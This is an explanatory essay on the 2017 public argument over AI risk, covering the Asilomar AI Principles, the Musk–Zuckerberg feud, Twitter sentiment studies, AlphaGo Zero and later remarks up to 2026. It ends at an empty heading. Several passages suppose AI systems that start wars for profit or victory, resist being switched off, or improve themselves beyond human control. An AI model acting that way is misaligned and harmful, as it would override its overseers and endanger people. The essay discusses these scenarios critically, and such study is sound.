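# The 2017 Twitter debate on AI risk: Musk, Zuckerberg and Slaughterbots

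## What "AI risk" meant on Twitter at the start of 2017, and the Asilomar Principles

In 2017, people on Twitter (now X) began a running argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. A few famous people did most of the arguing, and newspapers reported it. The loudest was Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, who quarrelled with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in July and tweeted about a third world war in September. *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, came out in November. "AI risk" meant at least three things in these exchanges, and people often answered a worry about one with reassurance about another.

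Some people in the debate feared losing control of the machines themselves, especially of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. At worst, they saw an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In this debate, AI safety means the work of keeping AI systems, especially very capable future ones, under control and working as intended. Value alignment is the part of that work concerned with designing systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. People cited self-play, training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, to show how quickly a machine might surpass the people who trained it.

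Others worried about competition. The term "AI arms race" can mean a contest between states for military superiority or for superiority in AI generally, and a tweet rarely has room to specify which. A narrower fear was about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. A machine doesn't have to be very intelligent to fit that definition.

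"AI risk" could also mean the harm that automated systems were already doing through bias, surveillance and decisions nobody was accountable for. Work on these problems is called AI ethics. Many people who cared about them made the "distraction argument", that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

Musk had warned a large Twitter audience about losing control of AI well before 2017. On 3 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (both tweets are quoted in Pasick (2014), *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands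 over to the real system. Users retweeted and favorited the line about nukes thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'*, and ABC News covered the story the next day in Newcomb (2014), *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner that November, as Metz (2018) later reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

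### Twenty-three principles in a long weekend

Researchers were meanwhile organising, largely through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014. After a conference in Puerto Rico, FLI produced two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. Its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that the letters had tens of thousands of supporters. FLI held a follow-up conference in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Participants addressed control, weapons and present harms in a single document.

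The conference ran for two and a half days, from 6 to 8 January, after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists just under 160 people, including Bostrom, Musk, Facebook's Yann LeCun and the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. Musk was also a sponsor.

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the principles were drafted. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlap among these opinions to draft a set of principles, surveyed the attendees before the meeting, and heavily revised the draft based on their answers. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the new version. They improved some principles, added several, and sometimes produced competing versions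 of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The 90% threshold required broad agreement, which favoured whichever wording gave the fewest people a reason to object. If everyone on Conn's list answered, about sixteen objectors could block a sentence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was at one of the drafting tables, called most of the candidates "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. His own table had a calm and lucid discussion under a Harvard philosophy professor, but elsewhere some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very invested in it. His girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The finished list doesn't show how heated some discussions were. At least 84 such initiatives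 existed when Mittelstadt (2019) raised this concern in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warning that consensus on high-level principles can hide deep political and normative disagreement.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its principles into three groups: Research Issues (1 to 5), Ethics and Values (6 to 18) and Longer-term Issues (19 to 23). Four of the principles matter most for the arguments of 2017.

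Principle 10, Value Alignment, states that "Highly autonomous AI systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviors can ...". Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who signed, told FLI that the problem can arise without rebellious robots, since machines will "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". In 2017 nobody knew how to provide that assurance. The leading idea Alexander heard about at the conference was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer sets a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the system observes behaviour, such as that of humans, and infers the reward behind it. One difficulty is that people often act against their own values. A related proposal was to have the system treat its reward signal only as evidence about a goal it understands imperfectly. Such a system would have less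 reason to resist a person reaching for the off switch, because the person might know the goal better. The technical people thought this possible but expected it to require rebuilding reinforcement learning.

Two of the principles concern different kinds of race. Race Avoidance (number 5) is about developers: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Alexander reports the reasoning from the conference. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains an enormous advantage, each would like time to test its system but would lose that advantage by waiting, so both probably skip the tests. AI Arms Race (number 18) is about weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The AI researcher Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, told FLI that the AI going into such weapons was worrying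 because it was "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. Neither principle covers a general contest between states for superiority in AI. The closest is number 23, which would reserve superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

Principle 19, Capability Caution, drew the most reservations from people who signed anyway. It reads: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." Taken literally, this is hard to dispute and contains no forecast. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but complained that it hinted at an imminent danger and so distracted from nearer ones. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case by default. He told FLI that if the worst never comes, no harm has been done. That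 holds only if the planning doesn't take away anything needed elsewhere, and Weld's complaint about distraction implies that it does.

More of the list deals with present harms than the press coverage would suggest. It includes principles on finding out why a system caused harm, auditable explanations when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, privacy, and shared prosperity. But the words "bias" and "discrimination" appear in none of the 23 principles, and "fair" appears once, in a question about updating legal systems.

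Musk drew attention to the principles in a series of tweets on 30 January, and within days news reports were presenting them in different ways. *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (2017), by GeekWire and Cosmic Log, took its headline from brain implants, which his tweets went on to discuss. Newsweek presented the principles as a warning of an "AI arms race", as relayed by Kirkpatrick (2017) in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*. Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I.* described them as guidelines so that "maybe artificial intelligence won't kill us all".

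The Asilomar Principles had more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk whose founders had spoken at the conference. FLI's counter now shows 5,720. An older breakdown on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third of the signatories at that point were researchers. *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code*, in The Irish Times, names LeCun, who ran AI research for Zuckerberg, among the early endorsers, so signing evidently did not commit anyone to Musk's view of the danger.

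### Whose principles were they?

Blue and Hogan later published the fullest scholarly criticism, *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They charge that the Asilomar process promoted longtermism, kept the public out and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the distant future is a moral priority, which in practice puts existential risk near the top of the agenda. The evidence is stronger for some of these charges than for others.

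The conference programme only partly reflected longtermist concerns. Bostrom spoke, and of the five main sessions, one dealt with superintelligence and another with human-level AI. The other three covered economics, law, policy and ethics, with panellists from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. The scholar Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the industry, sat on the panel on AI and law. Only five of the 23 principles are listed under "Longer-term Issues". The programme and principles don't seem to fit Blue and Hogan's description of a meeting devoted to existential risks and doomsday speculation.

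Alexander admired the conference, but his account gives their charge some support. He described it as partly a "coming-out party" for work on AI safety. One especially popular speaker argued for "breaking the taboo" and told of a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. In Alexander's half-joking account, respectable topics such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons gave sceptical researchers a reason to come, and the organisers slipped an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle. Everyone went home knowing that everyone else thought alignment research valuable, he wrote, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If he is right, the meeting did set an agenda, by drawing in sceptics and applauding AI safety work in front of them. Whether this counts against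 the meeting depends on whether the taboo deserved to go.

Blue and Hogan also make two errors. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on FLI's list. The lower figure would, if anything, help their case, since a smaller meeting is more exclusive. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critics of AI whose absence they find conspicuous, but she is in the group photograph that Conn published. The others they name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are not on the list, so their point about who attended still holds in a weaker form.

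The charge that FLI restricted public engagement is the best supported. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* calls FLI's conferences "invite-only" and defends the practice on the ground that meetings of experts improve common understanding. Every survey in the drafting process went to attendees. FLI did open moderated web pages for comment, introduced in Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, but by then the text was finished. In its defence, FLI said it aimed only to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision at all, and one signatory told the institute that the list was a kind of "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House. That answers the complaint that FLI made its principles up, but does little to answer the complaint about the public, because the earlier proposals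 also came from experts. Within days, Hibbard (2017) pointed out in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems* that people differ over what a healthy society is, and that unless AI developers are open about their systems, the public has to trust "technology elites" to settle what the principles mean.

Industry was clearly represented at Asilomar. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, noted that participants seemed to come mainly from academia and industry, and staff of Google and Microsoft sat on the scientific organising committee. It is harder to show that the principles served industry. Blue and Hogan's best evidence is the comparison with 1975, when the biologists' recommendations on containment became guidelines for federally funded research within about a year. Nothing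 similar followed the Asilomar AI Principles. Signing them was voluntary and breaking them carried no penalty, and Mittelstadt argues more generally that AI development lacks the legal and professional accountability that makes medical ethics effective. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) honoured the principles by reproducing all 23, but did not enforce them. Unenforced principles are convenient for companies, but Blue and Hogan do not identify a regulation that these ones prevented or delayed, so the charge remains a plausible suspicion.

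### What Twitter users were saying

All of this concerns a small and unusual group of people. Two studies tried to find out what a larger number were tweeting.

For *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) gathered tweets from February 2017, the month after the conference, where Kambhampati had sat on the policy panel. They searched for four hashtags (#ai, #artificialintelligence, #machinelearning and #bigdata) and, after removing duplicates, had 0.2 million tweets by 33,000 users. To build a comparison group of experts, they started with 100 hand-picked accounts, added the accounts those people followed, and kept users whose profiles contained AI vocabulary and no words suggesting politics, business or the news media. This left 9,851 accounts. They then ran both sets of tweets through LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed categories such as positive and negative emotion.

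General users scored 0.82 for positive emotion and 0.248 for negative, while experts scored 3.25 and 0.60. Manikonda and Kambhampati concluded that experts are more negative about AI than other users. The experts' negative score was about 2.4 times as high, but their positive score was about four times as high. Experts therefore used more emotional words of both kinds, and their ratio of positive to negative was 5.4, compared with 3.3 for general users. The negative score alone is weak evidence that the people who know AI best fear it most. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found a large gap in enthusiasm between experts and the American public.

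The largest share of general users' AI tweets, 37%, concerned the effects of automation on the future, a topic with typical words such as "jobs", "business" and "revolution". Among experts, the largest topic, at 25%, was the technical work of building models. Manikonda and Kambhampati also computed which words appeared in similar contexts. For "robots", these included "rogue" among general users and "killer" among experts. For "privacy", they included "bias" and "discrimination" among general users. All three dangers therefore came up in the tweets, but these word lists show only association, not how often anyone raised them.

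The study has several limitations. A word count can give a joke about killer robots much the same score as a sincere fear of them. Some of the engagement figures contradict each other, since the median tweet in both groups has zero retweets, yet about 70% of tweets are reported to have at least one. The study identified "experts" by words in their Twitter profiles, and about half of them fit none of the categories of student, academic or industry professional. The most important limitation for this topic is that a hashtag search like this one would have missed famous tweets such as Musk's two from August 2014, which had no hashtag.

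*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) uses Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study the influence of famous voices. It draws on the social amplification of risk, a theory that people and institutions strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on, so public alarm can grow with the talk about a danger even when the damage does not. Neri and Cozman found that the image of AI risk on Twitter was mostly one of existential risk, and that it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Prominent experts drove this change by taking public positions, while actual disasters played no comparable part.

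The timing fits a run of warnings better than any single tweet. Musk made his remark about nukes in the third quarter of 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that AI could end mankind. Accidents did not create an image of extinction, but this is less surprising than it sounds because no accident had come close to causing one. The finding doesn't show whether the warnings were right, since true and false alarms can spread in the same way.

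The term "expert" is also problematic in this study, for a different reason. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 and concluded that the famous people giving them were mostly "expanding experts", who were distinguished in other fields but whose knowledge of AI was questionable, and that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. A physicist or a rocket entrepreneur could change the public image of AI without belonging to the kind of group that Manikonda and Kambhampati had sampled. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though one describes experts spreading alarm and the other describes experts sounding cheerful.

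Neither study covers people who do not tweet, and neither included a survey of what people believed. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) later combined Twitter posts with questionnaires, including one that 1,013 people answered in 2018. The older studies provide only background on the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. Neri and Cozman's twelve-year period includes the quarrel, but they were tracing how the image of AI risk arose, and the tweets that Manikonda and Kambhampati collected date from five months before it.

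## Could AI escape human control? Musk, Zuckerberg and AlphaGo Zero

Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg began away from Twitter, at a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Before addressing jobs, Musk said that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be "really concerned about it", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He thought people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked for regulation.

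Musk gave the governors a better example than the line about robots in the street that newspapers repeated. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he imagined an AI using hacking and disinformation to start a war because war would push up defence investments. He had told a fuller version in a Werner Herzog documentary, which *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) quotes. In that version, a hedge fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. The AI does this because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, not because anyone built it to be malicious. The Asilomar principle on value alignment addresses this problem.

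Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took questions on Facebook Live while smoking meat in his garden in Palo Alto. A viewer said that AI was Musk's largest fear for the future and asked what Zuckerberg thought. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* gives the fullest text of his reply. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called "pretty irresponsible". He said AI was already helping to diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and that self-driving cars could remove one of the top causes of death. He argued that anyone arguing against AI was therefore arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and he didn't see how people could do that "in good conscience".

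Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user tagged Musk in a post linking to a story about the broadcast. Musk replied: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." According to *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017), Musk had 10.6 million followers. When another user asked him for a well-written blog post with strong arguments, he answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon.

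By June 2018, when Metz reproduced the reply, it had 36,000 likes, and Twitter counted 10,800 people "talking about this". The 2014 tweet about nukes had 3,115 likes and 3,230 people talking about it. The comparison is rough because Musk's following had grown in the meantime, but the reply, an insult with no argument, drew more than ten times as many likes as the original warning. Neri and Cozman found that prominent people shaped the image of AI risk on Twitter, and the reply is a fair example of what they contributed.

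The talk with "Mark" had taken place over dinner at Zuckerberg's house on 19 November 2014. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other executives joined them, Metz reports, and the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Musk did not change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he said, as LeCun remembered it. A few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The two men had therefore disagreed for well over two years, and Zuckerberg had one of the field's leading researchers on his side, so ignorance is not a very good explanation for their disagreement.

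On the Tuesday evening, Zuckerberg published a Facebook post, archived as Zuckerberg (2017), *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award*. The post did not mention Musk, but Vanian read it as a reply because a prize at a leading computer vision conference suggests more than a "limited" understanding. If it was a reply, it did not address Musk's question of whether anyone could control much more capable systems, since the prize was for work on machine vision.

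On a Tesla earnings call in August, Musk said that government should first get "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight, and then decide on rules. He complained of "straw man" accounts of his position and said he did not want to stop the development of AI, which he expected to bring great benefits. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, saw some pragmatism in these remarks. Musk took a more alarmed tone on Twitter on the night of 11 August, when North Korea was threatening a missile strike on Guam. He tweeted that AI carried "Vastly more risk than North Korea" and attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win". Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk: AI Poses 'Vastly More Risk Than North Korea'*, also quotes a calmer second tweet, in which Musk wrote that nobody likes regulation, but cars, planes, food and drugs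 are all subject to it because they can endanger the public, and "AI should be too".

### Which premises contradict each other?

Musk told the governors that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests, and companies resist for years. He thought this had been bad but bearable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because those dangers hurt some people but society survived and could learn from them. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to set up the agency, so he argued that regulation has to come before the disaster. He also argued that only a regulator can make every company pause at once, because a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals ("they will crush you") and its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. People at Asilomar had worried about the same competitive pressure.

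Musk's argument assumes, without saying so, that small disasters won't come first. Aviation regulators learned from crashes, and AI regulators could learn in the same slow way if AI systems fail in limited and visible ways long before they can threaten civilisation. His argument holds only if the dangerous step comes suddenly or people ignore the early failures. He also gave the governors no estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and he didn't explain how regulators could become "convinced that it is safe to proceed" when researchers had no test for that.

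Zuckerberg argued that AI will save lives on the roads and in hospitals, and that raising the alarm is irresponsible because it slows AI down and people die who could have lived. Musk did not dispute that AI would save lives. His own company was working on self-driving cars, and Metz notes that he later scolded journalists for ignoring the deaths such cars could prevent. Zuckerberg did not deny any step in Musk's argument. He said nothing about how regulation comes about or whether anyone could reverse a catastrophe, he did not say that superintelligence was impossible, and he granted that "you need to be careful about how you build it".

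Musk and Zuckerberg did disagree about slowing AI development. Musk complained of straw men in August, but in July he had wanted regulators to tell companies to "really pause and make sure this is safe", so Zuckerberg had some reason to think he was calling for delay. But Zuckerberg did not show that pausing the most advanced systems would delay safer cars. Drug regulators face much the same objection, because slow approval hurts waiting patients, but most people still want drugs tested.

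Suppose a pause did delay all of AI's benefits by a year. Road accidents kill about 1.3 million people a year worldwide, so if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, 1.3 million more people would die because of the pause. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 6,000. Zuckerberg needed to argue either that the danger was smaller than that or that a pause would not reduce it, but he did not try. Musk did not try to argue that a pause would reduce the danger, which he needed to do because multiplying a guess by 7.5 billion can justify nearly anything.

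### What AI researchers replied

Many researchers took Zuckerberg's side. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington told Wired that he and others had tried without success to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI", as Vanian reports. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017), AI leaders generally expected computers to take several decades to come close to human intelligence, and some doubted they ever would.

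Metz obtained a recording of a more heated discussion at a private conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. The podcaster Sam Harris warned that a race towards AI might leave researchers no time to make superintelligence safe. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, answered, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then came up from the audience and spent three minutes attacking Harris's view. He said current systems were so limited that worrying so much about superintelligence made no sense. He added that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists theirs was "very much a fringe argument".

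Etzioni had a point about who was raising the alarm, and Galanos later found something similar. But Etzioni had been at Asilomar, where nine panellists were asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone before Musk said yes. Musk said "No", and the room laughed because everyone knew he didn't mean it. Thinking superintelligence possible is not the same as thinking it urgent, but the limits of current systems were a poor guide to the next ones. In January 2016, Google's DeepMind had unveiled a machine that could beat a professional at the board game Go, two weeks after LeCun called such a machine unlikely.

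Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He told Metz that the threat had not arrived, but that researchers should use the "downtime" to prepare for when things got serious. This view was convenient for Hassabis, who intended to keep building AI, but it also had the advantage of not depending on a guess about when the threat would arrive.

### Three days of self-play

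In October 2017 DeepMind gave both sides something more concrete to argue about. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a paper in Nature. They started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Self-play then runs as a loop:

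1. Before each move the program looks ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, exploring further along the moves that look promising, and ends with a revised set of move probabilities that is usually better than the network's first guess.
2. It picks a move from the revised probabilities and then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the revised probabilities, and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual result.
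4. The adjusted network plays the next games. Looking ahead now starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves still.

Training uses no human games. For each position, it adjusts the network to reduce $(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$, where $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's estimate of that result, $p$ is its first guess at the move probabilities and $\pi$ is the revised set. A further term keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

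The program began by playing at random. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It needed four of Google's specialised chips for the match, while the older program needed 48. A larger network trained for 40 days, over 29 million games, and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it was worse at playing Go.

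Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether AI might go from modest to overwhelming very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought that one project with the right design could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations accumulating specialised tools and knowledge, which no single project could outpace. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's result as evidence for his side. He argued that a newcomer should have been held back by lacking centuries of human Go knowledge, but the program discarded all of it and played better.

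In *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017), Hanson answered that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat humans at something, such as methods for sorting lists. Doing most of the work in an economy had always taken complicated combinations of these tools, and he argued that AlphaGo Zero, as one more good tool, was not much evidence that this would change.

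Hanson seems to have been right about what a single result in Go can show. The rules of Go determine exactly who won, and the program can play millions of games at no risk to anyone. Neither is true of driving or medicine. The "three days" were the length of one training run, which came after years of research. Silver and colleagues rate the successive versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The 2015 version scored 3,144, the one that beat Lee Sedol 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. The last gain was the smallest of the three, and the largest was made by Master, which had learned from human games.

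Yet part of Yudkowsky's point still holds. AlphaGo passed the human level without slowing down, beating the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, a much stronger player, five months later. This pace matters more for Musk's hidden premise than the three days do, because an agency that takes years to set up would have missed the whole advance. But Go could show only that such speed was possible in a game, and a regulator would have had to decide whether that was enough warning.

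Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on Facebook and on blogs, and most of the people who had liked Musk's put-down on Twitter probably did not see the exchange.

### The two men in 2026

Zuckerberg now describes the technology very differently, but he is still optimistic about it. In July 2025 he signed Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which says that superintelligence is "now in sight" and will raise "novel safety concerns". He also wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. On 23 July 2026, nine years to the day after the broadcast from his garden, he posted a video advertisement with the line "Call us optimists", as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reports.

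In his longest statement, published on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he takes the loss of control seriously. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not let its system direct substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. But such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everybody else's AI combined. Musk similarly told the governors that companies must race or be crushed.

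Musk had concluded that a regulator should hold everyone back. Zuckerberg wants many AI systems to check one another, with most of the computing power serving individual people's goals, and he warns against any policy that delays American releases "even by a month". He told an interviewer that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But a balance among AI systems lasts only if none improves much faster than the rest, and in his own hundredfold example one does. Whether that could happen is the question that divided Yudkowsky and Hanson. Zuckerberg also reasons that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, someone must have solved alignment. But people rely on many things they cannot inspect, and an agent that plans recipes well is weak evidence that a system rewriting itself in a data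 centre would be aligned.

Musk still feared AI when he began building it himself. He called for a pause in AI development, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He said it planned "to build a good AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn any task a human can) whose purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). When xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" (Fortune, 2026). By August he was explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason. Musk had given a clearer reason in his 2017 speech, which was that without a regulator no company can risk stopping.

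Musk has also revised his comparison of humanity to a biological boot loader for machine intelligence. In October 2026, he suggested that humanity's success might lie in spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026).

Musk and Zuckerberg still disagree about slowing AI development. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right" on X, as Prior (2026) reported in *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Zuckerberg held that each company should make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expected market forces and competition to push companies to do so, according to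 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounds less sure. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, that he had worked out with the company's AI, Claude. Wang responded on X that the result, if it held up, might begin an era of AI that humans were not prepared for. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over fully unconstrained self-improvement, and he criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Giella (2026) notes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Musk boasted on X the same Sunday about SpaceX's plans for superintelligence.

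## Competition between states and autonomous weapons: the World War III tweets and Slaughterbots

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin gave an open lesson to students in Yaroslavl, and schools across Russia followed it by video. He called AI the future of all humankind and said that it brought enormous opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the world, as it already shared its nuclear technology.

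The comparison with nuclear technology makes the promise less generous, since Russia sells other countries nuclear power stations but not warheads. Still, Putin had warned against a monopoly as well as saying that the leader in AI would rule the world. Fortune's report on Musk's reaction, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (Gajanan, 2017), includes only the line about ruling the world.

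Musk reacted on Monday 4 September, three weeks after he had tweeted that AI was a greater risk than North Korea. He named China, Russia and "soon all countries w strong computer science", and wrote: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In another tweet he wrote that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war "if it decides that a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory".

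### Leaders who start a war, and machines that do

Musk's claim about competition depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that expects a rival to gain lasting control of world affairs has a reason to attack while it still can, and Putin had just talked about AI in those terms. But the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without fighting each other directly, largely because each could have destroyed the other even after a first strike. A lead in AI would weaken this deterrence only if it removed, or seemed to remove, the ability to retaliate. In theory, AI surveillance could do this by tracking mobile missiles and submarines. That may remain difficult, but a state that merely fears it has a reason to build more warheads.

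Fear can also hold governments back. If every power expects that seeking a monopoly on AI would provoke sabotage or attack, none may try. Musk didn't explain why competition would lead to war rather than this kind of standoff. He also called competition the "most likely cause" without naming the other causes he was comparing it with.

A machine could start a war without an ambitious leader, but only if someone gave the AI control of weapons or the AI took it, and nobody was in a position to stop the strike. Gajanan compared the idea to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. The system's goal matters most, as Musk's wording suggests. Suppose a system gives its side a 10% chance of winning if it strikes first and 5% if it waits. Striking is then the "most probable path to victory", and a system whose only goal is victory will strike, even if both countries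 are ruined in the other 90% of cases. A president who wants the country to survive would wait. The hedge fund story that Musk told Werner Herzog follows the same reasoning, but the goal there is profit.

In 1983, the year of the film, a real computer reported an attack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, saw a warning that the United States had fired five nuclear weapons, and protocol required him to tell his superiors. Luisa Rodriguez writes that reporting it would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov correctly judged from context and gut feeling that the alarm was false. Musk's scenario requires a government to remove people like Petrov from the process.

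One reason a government might do so is speed. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that militaries have to react faster when their rivals do. He compared the danger to stock market flash crashes, when trading programs react to one another within milliseconds, and asked whether there could be a "flash war". This is more plausible than Musk's version because it only requires two automated systems to escalate faster than an officer can step in, without either concluding that war is the way to win.

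### Three kinds of race

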